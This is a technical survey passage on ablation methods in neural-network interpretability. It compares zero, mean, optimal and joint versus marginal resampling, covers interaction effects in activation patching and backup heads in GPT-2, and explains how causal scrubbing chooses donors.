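In *Causal scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2022) prefer resampling for testing the claim that a module (a part of a network) doesn't matter to some behaviour. One of their objections to zero and mean ablation is that they take the network off-distribution in an unprincipled way. For example, if a module's activations lie on a ring in two dimensions, their mean is near the centre, where no input puts them. McGrath and colleagues likewise call resampling probably the most principled option, because every replacement is a set of activations that occurred naturally. Only joint resampling has this advantage, since marginal resampling can create off-distribution combinations.

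Setting a module to a constant can also change measured performance for reasons unrelated to the module's importance. Chan and colleagues imagine a model that predicts a number and gives larger answers when one module is set to its mean. Training didn't constrain the model's behaviour at that value, because the module doesn't take it on real inputs. Suppose the module is unimportant on the inputs under study, but setting it to its mean adds 1 to every answer. If the model normally guesses 2 too high, its error grows to 3 and the module looks useful, but if it normally guesses 2 too low, its error shrinks to 1 and the module looks harmful. According to Chan and colleagues, using activations from random inputs instead avoids both mistakes.

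Their remaining objection is that replacing an activation with a constant removes variation the model may depend on. Their example is a model with three modules, M1, M2 and M3, trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The model normally computes its output from M1 and M2, but when dropout switches off M2, it uses M3 instead and performs almost as well. If M2 has a mean of zero, zero and mean ablation both affect the rest of the model as dropout would. The model uses M3, performance hardly changes, and an experimenter concludes that M2 was irrelevant. Resampling M2 gives the model a normal-looking but wrong value, which it still uses, so performance falls.

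Chan and colleagues call the three-module example somewhat unrealistic, but later layers in real language models do compensate for damage. When McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the predicted word, and some feedforward layers reduced that word's score less than usual. These effects were strongest at the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost score. The model had been trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause of this compensation. In the three-module example, resampling exposes the use of M2 because M3 stays inactive. But McGrath and colleagues ablated the layers by resampling, so a real network may compensate for resampled values too.

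### The case for an optimal constant

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) defends replacing activations with constants, though usually not zero or the mean. It defines a total ablation as one whose replacement value is independent of the current input. Zero ablation, mean ablation, and joint and marginal resampling are all total ablations. Conditional resampling is not, because a donor that shares the current input's class label carries information about that input.

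According to Li and Janson, replacing a value can do two kinds of damage. It can delete information that the network needs, and it can insert false information, which they call spoofing. Spoofing can make the network treat the input as a different one or give it a conflicting mixture that never occurred in training. Suppose a classifier has two equally common inputs with different correct labels, and one unit determines its answer. If the classifier handled the unit's removal sensibly, it would give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of log 2. If it receives the unit's value from the other input, it gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the loss is infinite. Both interventions remove the same information, so Li and Janson attribute the extra loss to spoofing.

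Li and Janson's method, optimal ablation, sets a unit to the constant that gives the lowest average loss. They search for this constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean. No total ablation can have a lower expected loss than the true optimum. The replacement in a total ablation is independent of the input, so the expected loss is an average of the losses from different constants, and an average cannot be lower than its lowest term. The mean is optimal in the special case where the loss is the squared distance from the original output, the readout is linear in the unit, and the unit is independent of the factors that multiply it. Li and Janson therefore present their method as an extension of mean ablation to nonlinear networks.

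Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using sentences in which two people go somewhere and one gives something to the other, and the model must supply the recipient's name. They measured loss as the distance between the outputs of the ablated and original models. For the median attention head or feedforward block, the loss under optimal ablation was 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 11.1% of that under zero ablation. If they are right about spoofing, it accounts for most of the loss under the other methods.

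Optimal ablation also made circuits that researchers had found by hand look better. For the sentence task, the best circuit of the same size had a loss 29% lower than the hand-found circuit's under optimal ablation. Under the other methods, circuits smaller than the hand-found one had losses 84–85% lower than it did. Li and Janson take this as support for their method, since the researchers had chosen the circuits through detailed study of the model. Their argument depends on those circuits being nearly right.

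Optimal ablation gives a loss of zero in both worked examples, because setting both units to 1 always produces the correct output. The output never varies, so the units carry no information about the input that the readout needs. Li and Janson would therefore count all the damage from marginal resampling as spoofing. But for a researcher asking whether the readout responds to the relation between a and b, this damage is the evidence, because the conflicting pairs reveal the response.

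Optimal ablation produces a loss when the relation varies from input to input, but the loss doesn't show that the relation is its source. If the bits in the first example were independent, the output would be 1 on half of the inputs and 0 on the rest. The best constants would then give an output of 0.5 and an average squared error of 0.25. A readout that only copied bit a would have the same loss under optimal ablation.

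The two sides also disagree about what an ablation should measure in a network trained with dropout. Li and Janson argue that zero ablation measures deletion accurately in such a network, because the later layers have learned to treat zero as missing information. In the three-module example, zero ablation correctly shows that the model can manage without M2, and resampling correctly shows that the model uses M2 when it is present. Chan and colleagues want to know whether the model uses a component, while Li and Janson ask how well the model could perform without it. Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation may cause the model to use mechanisms that it did not previously use for the task, such as M3. They think a model is unlikely to have many such mechanisms for a complex task, because the redundancy would waste capacity.

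### Matching the ablation to the question

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. In the sentence task, a model must determine that a name comes next and then choose the right name. They recommend zero ablation for finding a circuit that does both, and mean ablation for one that only chooses the name. Mean ablation over similar prompts preserves what those prompts have in common, including the signs that a name should follow.

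One clean test uses a tiny transformer that researchers compiled from a program rather than trained. At each position in a string, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its attention heads uses the input only for each character's position. Positions are the same in every string, so resampling preserves this information and the connection seems unnecessary, while zero ablation destroys it and the connection seems essential. Earlier work defined the correct circuit with zero ablation but searched for it with resampling, and its search algorithms appeared to fail. When Miller and colleagues used resampling for both, and had every algorithm ablate individual connections, all three algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly.

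Resampling also cannot test a relation between two units that are each constant across inputs. Neither joint nor marginal resampling changes their values, even if the readout compares them. Zeroing one of the two would show whether the comparison matters. Marginal resampling works in the first worked example because the bits vary across inputs, although their equality does not.

Miller and colleagues also measured how much the choice of ablation method matters for published circuits in trained models, by ablating everything outside a circuit and checking how much of the full model's performance remained. For the sentence-task circuit in GPT-2, performance was lower with resampling than with mean ablation, though the difference was statistically significant only when they ablated whole components rather than the connections between them. Performance under mean ablation rose with the number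 of prompts used to compute the mean. A mean over a single prompt is the same as joint resampling with one fixed donor, so adding prompts gradually moves the procedure from joint resampling towards mean ablation.

The largest disagreement came from a circuit in Pythia 2.8B, a language model, for recalling whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When resampling replaced mean ablation, the circuit's accuracy fell to 0%. Guessing would give 33%, roughly what Miller and colleagues saw when they mean-ablated the whole model. The donor athlete always played a different sport from the current one, so the imported activations pushed the model towards a wrong answer, as in the classifier example. The zero therefore depends partly on how donors were chosen. If they were random and the three sports equally common, a model that always followed the donor would be right a third of the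 time. Miller and colleagues say the result doesn't refute the original study, which aimed to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find a complete circuit.

Sometimes the choice of constant makes little difference. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, zero-ablated circuits for six tasks in five language models. For circuits made of attention heads and feedforward blocks, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by about as much as ablating another task's circuit. Their conclusions also held under mean ablation. They compared circuits under the same ablation, and such a comparison can hold when changing the ablation method shifts both results in the same direction.

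In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested four kinds of replacement while searching for backup heads in GPT-2 small. Three attention heads normally supply the name in the sentence task. Ablating all three lowers the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight known backup heads compensate. Ablating the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects added together. Their method ablates each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once with the three main heads already ablated, and ranks heads by how much the effect of ablating them grows. This growth reflects interactions between the head and the three main ones, much as zeroing the two bits separately and together revealed an interaction in the first worked example.

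The scores below are the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Replacement value | Ablating one head at a time | Conditional co-ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.603 | 0.941 |
| Mean | 0.753 | 0.974 |
| Resampled | 0.691 | 0.961 |
| Gaussian noise with matching mean and variance | 0.699 | 0.963 |

When Gong and colleagues ablated one head at a time, the choice of replacement value changed the score by up to 0.15, but with their own method it changed the score by only 0.033. Ablating heads in combination improved detection more than any change of replacement value did.

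Neither the sports result nor the co-ablation result isolates relations between activations. The sports experiment took all replacement values from one donor prompt, so it compared mean ablation with joint resampling. Gong and colleagues drew one activation for each head and kept it fixed, so their "resampled" condition is closer to ablation with a randomly chosen constant. They also drew separately for each head, so no condition gave several heads matching values from one prompt. Testing for relations would have required both joint and marginal resampling of the same heads.

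## What the difference between joint and marginal resampling measures

The joint-marginal difference is the expected loss under marginal resampling minus the expected loss under joint resampling of the same units. Both designs preserve each unit's marginal distribution and make the units' values independent of the current input, so they differ only in which values appear together. A positive difference means the network does worse when the values come from separate donors than from a single donor. The effect on the network's average output is easier to derive than the effect on its loss, which also depends on how much the output varies across donors.

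### When the expected output changes

Fix the current input, and let f be the network's output as a function of the resampled units. The gap in expected output is the average of f under joint resampling minus its average under marginal resampling. An additive readout has the form

f(x₁, …, xₖ) = g₁(x₁) + … + gₖ(xₖ)

The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and the average of each term depends only on one unit's marginal distribution. Both designs preserve the marginals, so the gap is zero however the units are paired. The functions g can be nonlinear and can depend on activations outside the set, so the gap can be zero even when a resampled unit interacts strongly with those activations.

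The gap is also zero for any readout if the units are independent on ordinary inputs, because joint and marginal resampling then produce the same combinations of activations with the same frequencies.

For two units, one formula covers every readout. Draw two donors at random, and call the units' values x and y on one donor and x′ and y′ on the other. Joint resampling produces the matched pairs (x, y) and (x′, y′), while marginal resampling produces the mixed pairs (x, y′) and (x′, y). The gap is therefore

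½ E[f(x, y) − f(x, y′) − f(x′, y) + f(x′, y′)]

The expression in brackets measures how much the effect of changing the first unit from x′ to x depends on whether the second is y or y′. It is zero for an additive readout, and *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) uses a nonzero value to detect interactions between a model's input features.

The formula becomes simpler for a quadratic readout, f = c + Σ bᵢxᵢ + ½ Σ hᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ, where the last sum runs over all i and j. Here hᵢⱼ is the mixed second derivative, the rate at which the effect of unit i changes as unit j increases. Terms that involve only one unit have the same average under both designs. The average of xᵢxⱼ is the product of the two means under marginal resampling, and that product plus the covariance of the two units under joint resampling. (Covariance is correlation multiplied by both standard deviations.) Subtracting leaves

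gap = Σ hᵢⱼ Cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ)

with each pair counted once. For the readout that multiplied two equal signs, h and the covariance are both 1, so the gap is 1. For the readout 1 − a − b + 2ab on two equal bits, h is 2 and the covariance is ¼, so the gap is 0.5. Both readouts are affine in each unit, so replacing marginal resampling with mean ablation would give the same gaps.

Covariances aren't enough to calculate the gap for readouts with kinks or higher-order terms. If the units are Gaussian, Price's theorem, from 1958, extends the formula. *A general version of Price's theorem* (Voigtlaender, 2017) gives a rigorous proof. For two Gaussian units with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected output changes with their correlation at a rate equal to the average mixed second derivative at that correlation. Integrating this rate from a correlation of zero, which corresponds to marginal resampling, to the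 units' actual correlation gives the gap. With more units, the rates add up over pairs, as in the version of the theorem in *A quantitative replica-symmetric bound for Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model* (2026).

Voigtlaender's proof also covers kinks, such as the one in the distance |a − b| between two units. The mixed second derivative of this distance is zero everywhere except on the line a = b, so a researcher computing it at randomly chosen activations would find no interaction. Yet for two units with a correlation of 0.8, the average distance rises from 0.50 under joint resampling to 1.13 under marginal resampling, entirely because of the kink.

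### When the loss changes but the readout only adds

Joint and marginal resampling give different expected outputs only if the activations are dependent and the readout contains an interaction between them. The loss can differ even without an interaction, because it can depend on the variance of the output. Suppose a network computes A + B, where each unit has mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is ρ. The expected output is 0 under both kinds of resampling, but the variance is 2 + 2ρ under joint resampling and 2 under marginal resampling, which removes the correlation.

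Suppose also that the correct output is the sum the network normally computes on the current input. The resampled sum has the same mean and is independent of the correct one, so the expected squared error is the variance of the correct sum plus that of the resampled sum.

| Correlation of A and B | Variance of the sum, joint | Variance of the sum, marginal | Loss, joint | Loss, marginal | Joint-marginal difference |
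|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 2 | 7.2 | 5.6 | −1.6 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| −0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 |

The network does the same thing in every row, but the difference ranges from −1.6 to 1.6. After resampling, the units carry no information about the current input, so any variation they cause is error. When the units are positively correlated, values from one donor tend to push the sum in the same direction. Values from separate donors partly cancel, so breaking the dependence improves performance. When the units are negatively correlated, values from one donor tend to cancel. Values from separate donors cancel less, so breaking the dependence worsens performance.

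Statisticians derived the formula behind the joint column for models with several input variables. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2014), in *Grouped variable importance with random forests*, measure the importance of a group of variables by shuffling all of them with one shared permutation. If the group's contribution simply adds to that of the other variables, the squared error rises by twice the variance of the group's contribution, which gives the 7.2 and 0.8 in the table. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (2013) proves that shuffling a single variable in an additive model raises the squared error by twice the variance of that variable's term. Resampling A or B alone therefore raises the error by 2 in every row. These two increases add up to 4, so a difference between their sum and the increase from joint resampling isn't evidence of an interaction in the readout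 either.

The interaction comes from the loss function. The mixed second derivative of A + B is zero, but that of the squared error (A + B − t)², where t is the correct output, is 2. Multiplying this by the covariance of 0.8 gives the 1.6 in the table. *On perpetuities with light tails* (2017), a paper in probability theory, gives the general result. If a function curves upwards, as squared error does, applying it to the sum of two units gives a mixed second derivative that is never negative. With the marginals fixed, the function's expected value is highest when large values of one unit always go with large values of the other, and lowest when large values of one always go with small values of the other. The usual loss for a choice between two answers also curves upwards as a function of the model's log-odds, so units that push the log-odds in the same direction can cause the same problem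 in a classifier.

This explains how shuffling could improve the pooled decoder in *Population Decoding in Rat Barrel Cortex*, since pooling adds up the neurons' responses. It may also help explain why separate sampling improved the score in a causal scrubbing experiment on balanced parentheses.

With squared error, an experimenter can separate the effect of variance from that of interaction, because on each input

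expected loss = (average output − correct output)² + variance of the output

where the average and variance are over donors. For an additive readout, only the variance term differs between the designs. The experimenter can therefore average the outputs over many draws before computing the loss. If a clear difference remains, the readout isn't additive. In a language model, it is better to average the logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities, because the conversion would create interactions between units that only add to the logits.

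### Separating interaction from dependence

A network's performance may not reveal interaction and dependence even when both are strong. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) shows this with two versions of a target Y = X₁ + X₂ + cX₁X₂, where X₁ and X₂ are Gaussian features with variance 1. The first has c = 0 and independent features, while the second has c = √6 (about 2.45) and features with a correlation of 0.5.

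Each feature alone explains half the variance of Y in both versions, and the two together explain all of it. In the version with c = √6, the interaction increases what the features can predict together, but the correlation makes their information overlap by the same amount. A researcher could not tell the versions apart from how well each set of features predicts Y. But if a network computed Y from two units, the expected output under joint and marginal resampling would differ by 2.45 × 0.5 = 1.22 in the version with c = √6 and by 0 in the other.

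König and colleagues separate the two effects by fitting the best additive approximation to Y and treating the remainder as the pure interaction. With c = √6, the interaction adds 0.26 to the share of variance explained, and dependence subtracts the same amount. The remainder depends on the data as well as the function, so the same readout can have a different pure interaction on another set of inputs.

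Dependence can also make two features more informative together than separately, even if they don't interact. König and colleagues imagine an exam in which doing homework adds four points and attending a review session adds two, but students who do their homework tend to skip the session. Attendance alone doesn't predict a student's score, because the points gained by attending are offset by the points lost from less homework. Homework alone explains 2.25 units of variance, and both features together explain 3. If a network added these two contributions, marginal resampling would raise the variance of its output from 3 to 5, even though the network doesn't use the relation between homework and attendance.

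König and colleagues avoid marginal sampling because they want to learn about the data, and marginal sampling evaluates a model on combinations of values that the data may not contain. A researcher studying a readout can learn from how it responds to those combinations, provided that the response reflects what the readout does on ordinary inputs.

### What a difference of zero can hide

A readout can use a dependence that has no effect on its average output. In the earlier example where B was the square of A, a readout that multiplies A and B has an average output of zero under both designs, because A and B have zero covariance. But joint resampling gives outputs of −8, −1, 1 and 8, while marginal resampling also gives −4, −2, 2 and 4. Comparing the full output distributions would reveal this difference.

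Effects from different pairs of units can also cancel. If a readout computes ab − cd, and the covariance is 0.5 within each pair, giving all four units separate donors changes the average output by 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Block resampling can reveal the two effects. For example, giving a and b separate donors while c and d share one leaves a gap of 0.5. Effects can cancel across inputs too if other activations determine whether the readout computes ab or −ab, so it helps to examine the difference on each input before averaging.

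The effects of interaction and variance can cancel within a single input. Suppose a network computes a + b + ab from two Gaussian units with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and the correct output is 1.5. Under joint resampling, the average output is 0.5 and the variance is 4.25, so the expected squared error is 1² + 4.25 = 5.25. Under marginal resampling, the average output falls to 0, further from the correct output, but the variance falls to 3, so the expected squared error is again 1.5² + 3 = 5.25.

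*Reconstruction of natural images from responses of primate retinal ganglion cells* tested a readout with two such opposing effects, scoring it by the correlation between original and reconstructed images. When the readout used responses from the 150 milliseconds after an image appeared, shuffling each cell's trials separately lowered the score of about 0.76 by only 0.0004. With a single 10-millisecond window, which gave noisier responses, shuffling raised the score of 0.64 by 0.0071. In the longer window, the average size of the change per image, whether up or down, was only 0.0012, so large gains on some images weren't offsetting large losses on others, though opposing effects could still have cancelled within each image.

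Finally, both designs may reduce performance to chance. Suppose a model has to choose between three equally common sports, and the resampled units contain everything it uses to decide. With random donors, joint resampling reduces accuracy to about a third, because the model gives the donor's answer. Marginal resampling may also reduce it to about a third by giving the model a meaningless mixture. The difference is then about zero even if the readout relies entirely on relations within the set. Drawing every donor from inputs with the same correct answer as the original input raises accuracy under joint resampling, so accuracy under marginal resampling can be measurably lower.

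### Interaction effects in activation patching

Researchers more often measure interactions by activation patching, which runs a network on one prompt and replaces some of its activations with those from another. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the usual score for a single component includes its interaction with the rest of the network. Let a be the original prompt, a′ a counterfactual prompt, and M(a) the component's output on a. Y(a) is the network's output on a, and Y(a, M(a′)) is its output on a when the component's output comes from a′. Two experiments give two measures of the component's effect:

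- Running the network on a and inserting M(a′) gives the natural indirect effect, NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)).
- Running the network on a′ and inserting M(a) gives the pure indirect effect, PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′).

The natural indirect effect is the pure indirect effect plus an interaction term, INT. INT is the sum of the network's outputs on the two unpatched prompts minus the sum of its outputs in the two patched runs. This has the same form as the bracketed expression for two resampled units, with the component and its bypass as the two units. The bypass is everything that reaches later layers without passing through the component. In a transformer, the residual stream always provides a bypass.

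The natural and pure indirect effects can have opposite signs. Suppose the readout multiplies the component's sign by the bypass's sign, and both are +1 on prompt a and −1 on prompt a′. The output is 1 on either prompt, but −1 when the signs come from different prompts. The natural indirect effect is then 2, the pure indirect effect is −2 and INT is 4. The component seems helpful in one experiment and harmful in the other, although the output depends only on whether its sign matches the bypass's.

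Vaidvanathan and colleagues relate INT to the curvature of the later layers. Let δ_M and δ_B be the changes in the component's and the bypass's contributions to the residual stream between the two prompts. Integrating the output's second derivative along both changes gives

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the four combinations of contributions. INT is zero if either contribution doesn't change, or if the later layers are affine over that region.

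The curvature formula is closely related to the quadratic one. The covariance of two variables equals half the average product of their differences between two independent draws, an identity used in *A complement to the Chebyshev integral inequality* (2020). So if the second derivatives are constant, averaging half of INT over random pairs of prompts gives a sum of covariances, each multiplied by the corresponding mixed second derivative.

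Vaidvanathan and colleagues compared the two measures by ranking all of a model's attention heads by each one. In GPT-2 small, the rankings had a correlation of 0.996 on a grammar task where the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. On indirect object identification, a task in which the model supplies the recipient's name, the correlation was 0.919 when the counterfactual swapped the two names and 0.509 when it replaced all the names. With all the names replaced, it was as low as 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. A high correlation may therefore mean only that the prompts were similar. However, the amount of text changed does not reliably predict the correlation. In a task about comparing years, the counterfactual changed only the last two digits of a year, but the correlation was 0.513 in GPT-2 small and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL.

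Interactions were much rarer in transformers compiled from programs with Tracr, a tool researchers use to test methods for finding circuits. INT was zero, to within numerical error, in 99 of 129 such programs. In the other 30, it was zero for nearly half of the combinations of component and input where patching changed the output. Tracr stores each variable in a separate part of the residual stream, so the effects of two variables add unless an operation uses both. A method that works on these programs may therefore fail on trained networks.

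How far trained networks depart from addition also affects other predictions. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, studies a model in which components add their contributions to the residual stream and a linear readout makes a decision. In small trained transformers, this model predicted the effects of ablations less well when the measured interaction was larger (rank correlation −0.83 over 39 ablations). The interaction arises because an attention head's output passes through normalisation and a feedforward network in the same layer, so changing the head also changes what the feedforward network adds.

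Khemais also shows that an additive readout can look redundant even when its components don't interact. Suppose two components each contribute −1 on the current input and +2 on a counterfactual one, and the decision depends on the sign of their sum. Patching either component changes the sum from −2 to 1 and reverses the decision. Removing either one leaves −1, so the decision stays the same. The results differ because patching measures how much a component's contribution changes between the two inputs, while removal measures only its contribution on the current input.

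### Sets of components and backup heads

Patching several components at once introduces interactions among them. For two components A and B, Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that

effect of patching both = NIE(A) + NIE(B) + xINT(A, B)

where the cross-interaction xINT is how much the effect of patching one component changes once the other is already patched. Larger sets add a term for every group of two or more components. For the 26 attention heads in the published circuit for indirect object identification, there would be about 67 million such terms.

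Their experiments on this circuit used 1,000 pairs of prompts and measured GPT-2 small's preference for the right name over the wrong one as a difference in logits. Patching the 26 heads lowered this preference by 4.75, and patching the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. But patching all 144 lowered it by only 3.68, which implies a cross-interaction of about −2.5 between the two groups. The heads outside the circuit raise the preference for the right name while the circuit is intact, but lower it once the circuit is patched.

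Interactions also explain why researchers can miss the circuit's backup heads. Four of the eight backup heads behave like the three main heads that supply the name. These four ranked between 4th and 12th by pure indirect effect but between 15th and 128th by natural indirect effect, because their interactions with the rest of the model were negative. The most important main head fell from 1st to 12th because an interaction of −2.281 reduced its effect from 2.575 (pure) to 0.294 (natural).

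Ranking heads by pure indirect effect misses most of the nine heads that help the model detect and locate the repeated name. All nine were in the top 26 by natural indirect effect, but only one was in the top 26 by pure indirect effect. The counterfactual prompts contain no repeated name, so inserting one of these heads' outputs into such a prompt has little effect without the activity that normally accompanies it.

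A negative interaction with the rest of the model doesn't show that a head can substitute for the main heads. For three of the four similar backup heads, the effect of patching hardly changed after all three main heads were ablated. For another backup head, which had only a small interaction with the rest of the model, the effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31. Another hurt performance in the intact model, with an effect of −0.36, but improved it after the main heads were ablated, with an effect of 0.24. To find out which heads can replace which others, researchers need to ablate them in combination, which is how the backup heads were found when the circuit was first described.

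Even then, a cross-interaction need not come from curvature. Suppose an early component contributes 1 to the output on the current input and 0 on the counterfactual one, and a later component reads that value and contributes −0.4 times it. The output is 0.6. Patching the later component raises the output by 0.4, while patching the early one lowers it by 0.6. Patching both also lowers it by 0.6, so the cross-interaction is 0.4. The network is linear, but the effects don't add because patching the early component also changes the later one's contribution.

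In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that much apparent self-repair works this way. They gradually changed the signal in neurons that carried a model's judgement of whether a statement was true, and measured the contributions of later neurons and directions. In four models, the contributions of 68 of the 81 they tested varied roughly linearly with the signal, and 52 of these opposed it. In GPT-2 small's indirect object identification circuit, the intervention could reach ten heads, of which seven fitted the same pattern, all opposing the signal. On this account, the later components were already opposing the earlier one before it failed, rather than switching on when it did, and ablation removes the signal they oppose.

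The evidence for this linear pattern is good within the normal range of activations, where lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the results at other strengths. Beyond that range, the response levelled off. A large majority of the 81 neurons and directions opposed the signal, but this may not be typical, because Ahmad and colleagues chose ones that promoted or suppressed words for truth and falsity.

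Joint and marginal resampling avoid this source of cross-interaction. Both designs overwrite every unit in the set, so a change in the earlier component cannot affect the later one. In the linear example, the output is the sum of the two overwritten values, and the gap in expected output is zero.

### One counterfactual prompt or several donors

Vaidvanathan and colleagues took all the replacement values for each prompt from a single counterfactual prompt. Patching a whole set of components is therefore joint resampling from a chosen prompt. Patching one component combines its counterfactual value with the other components' responses to the current prompt. Marginal resampling combines values from different counterfactual prompts, which neither of these procedures does.

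Patching can show that a readout uses a combination of units without measuring how those units depend on each other across the data. Suppose two networks each multiply two signs, which are always equal in one network and independent in the other. In both networks, the two signs are +1 on the current input and −1 on the counterfactual input.

| | Signs always equal | Signs independent |
|---|---|---|
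| Output with neither sign patched | 1 | 1 |
| Output with either sign patched | −1 | −1 |
| Output with both signs patched | 1 | 1 |
| Cross-interaction | −4 | −4 |
| Average output, joint resampling | 1 | 0 |
| Average output, marginal resampling | 0 | 0 |

The cross-interaction is the same in both networks because it depends only on the readout and the two chosen inputs. The gap in expected output is 1 in the network with equal signs and 0 in the other, because it also depends on how often the signs match on ordinary inputs. If the signs are independent, averaging the cross-interaction over random pairs of inputs would give zero, since positive and negative values would cancel. But researchers usually choose counterfactual prompts to change several components in a particular way, so the values may not cancel in their experiments.

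To measure the joint-marginal difference, an experimenter needs at least one more counterfactual prompt. For two heads, the experimenter would run the model once with both heads' outputs from the same counterfactual prompt and once with their outputs from different ones. The same comparison could help explain why patching all 144 heads in GPT-2 small did less damage than patching only the 26 in the circuit. Patching all the heads gives them outputs from a single prompt, whereas patching only the circuit mixes outputs from the current and counterfactual prompts. Like patching all 144 heads from one prompt, patching each from a different counterfactual prompt would remove all the heads' information about the current prompt, but it would also break the agreement among their outputs.

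## Shared and separate samples in causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing requires the experimenter to decide whether several replacement activations should come from the same donor, which an explanation of a network often doesn't specify. The method turns an explanation into a list of permitted replacements, makes as many of them as possible at once and measures the loss, which should hardly change if the explanation is right. Many of the replacements come from separate donors, which can change the loss by breaking relations between activations that the explanation leaves out. In a test on balanced parentheses, breaking such relations made a flawed explanation look better.

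### From a hypothesis to a set of donors

A hypothesis in causal scrubbing consists of a graph of the network's computations, a simpler graph called the interpretation, and a mapping that pairs each node of the interpretation with a node of the network. The mapping implies that two inputs are interchangeable at a network node if the paired interpretation node has the same value for both, but it doesn't state which activation goes with which value.

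In an example from *Causal scrubbing*, each input includes three numbers. Component A supposedly represents whether the first number is above 3, and component B whether the second is. Component D reads both and supposedly represents whether at least one of them is above 3. Component C also feeds D, but the hypothesis treats it as unimportant. If the current input is (5, 6, 7), the procedure works backwards from the output:

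1. At least one of the first two numbers is above 3, so draw a random input for which this is also true, such as (8, 0, 4).
2. In (8, 0, 4), the first number is above 3 but the second is not. Take A's activation from another input whose first number is above 3, such as (6, 1, 9), and B's from one whose second number is not, such as (2, 3, 5).
3. Take C's activation from any input at all.
4. Let D compute its output from these three activations.

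In a deeper network, the same steps continue back to the input. The experimenter scores the final output against the correct answer for (5, 6, 7).

To allow all these replacements, causal scrubbing unrolls the network into a tree, with a separate copy of the input for every path to the output. A component that feeds two later components appears twice in the tree, and its two copies can have different donors. Marginal resampling instead gives each unit a single replacement value that all later components receive. The number of paths in the tree can grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation, which can make causal scrubbing slow.

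Causal scrubbing resamples important components conditionally, so the donor input must match the current input on a value in the interpretation. Two important components that feed the same node have separate donors, so the dependence between them survives only as far as the interpretation's values account for it. The match must be exact, which is difficult when a component represents a continuous quantity. The dataset must also contain suitable donors. For example, if a donor had to repeat one person's first name and surname at the same six token positions as the current text, probably no other text on the web would qualify, and the hypothesis would permit no real replacement.

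### How many donors for the unimportant inputs

Unimportant components can take their values from any input, but the experimenter must decide which of them share a donor. Suppose R and S are unimportant inputs to node V, while X and Y are unimportant inputs to node Z. The experimenter could use one donor for all four, one for each pair, or four separate donors. By default, causal scrubbing uses one for each pair, which is a form of block resampling. According to *Causal scrubbing*, all three options are reasonable, but they test slightly different hypotheses. Using more donors makes a hypothesis more specific because it permits more combinations of activations.

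The researchers give two reasons for not sampling every node separately. First, how a network is divided into nodes is partly a choice. An attention layer with eight heads can be one node or eight, so separate sampling would give it one donor or eight even though the network computes the same thing. Second, they want the activations to keep some of their usual correlations, although they aren't sure which ones matter. If every node had its own donor, they would immediately have to add claims about which nodes belong together to keep the loss from becoming very high.

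The default rule solves the problem of arbitrary nodes only for unimportant inputs to the same node. A researcher can still rewrite an important activation as a sum of several terms and give each term its own donor. The rewritten network computes the same function, but scrubbing it can give a different loss.

### What the maximum-entropy theorem guarantees

A and B have separate donors in the example, but a single input, (8, 0, 4), has both of their values in the interpretation. More generally, a lemma in *Causal scrubbing* shows that at every node of the tree, the interpretation's incoming values have the same joint distribution under scrubbing as on ordinary inputs.

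The proof starts at the output, where the input is a random draw from the dataset. The experimenter replaces this input with a random choice from the group of inputs that share its value at some node. The first draw falls in each group with probability proportional to the group's size, and the second is equally likely to pick any member of that group, so the replacement is also a random draw from the whole dataset. The same argument applies to each later replacement, so the input chosen at every node follows the dataset's distribution. The interpretation's values entering the node are the ones this input produces, so they have their usual joint distribution.

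The theorem adds that scrubbing preserves as little else as possible. Of all the joint distributions of donors that satisfy the lemma, scrubbing draws from the one with the highest entropy. To prove this, let y be the interpretation's value at a node, x the inputs to that node, and z the other values chosen so far. Since x determines y,

H(x, z) = H(y, z) + H(x) − H(y) − I(x; z | y)

where the last term measures how much x reveals about z once y is known. The lemma fixes H(x) and H(y), and H(y, z) is already as large as possible from the previous step. The total is therefore highest when the last term is zero. Scrubbing makes it zero by choosing x at random from the possibilities that match y, regardless of z.

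In the earlier example with four inputs, suppose that, under the hypothesis, it matters only whether each unit is low (0 or 1) or high (2 or 3). Causal scrubbing is then equivalent to marginal resampling within each class, so the pairs have 3 bits of entropy, compared with 2 bits under joint resampling and 4 bits under marginal resampling across all four inputs. A and B are still both low or both high, but they are no longer always equal. If the readout uses their exact equality, the loss can change even though the lemma holds.

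The theorem doesn't determine how many donors the unimportant inputs should have. Before applying it, the researchers merge the unimportant inputs to each node into a single node, whose value in the interpretation is constant. Merging them differently would change the constraints and therefore the maximum.

### Testing an explanation of balanced parentheses

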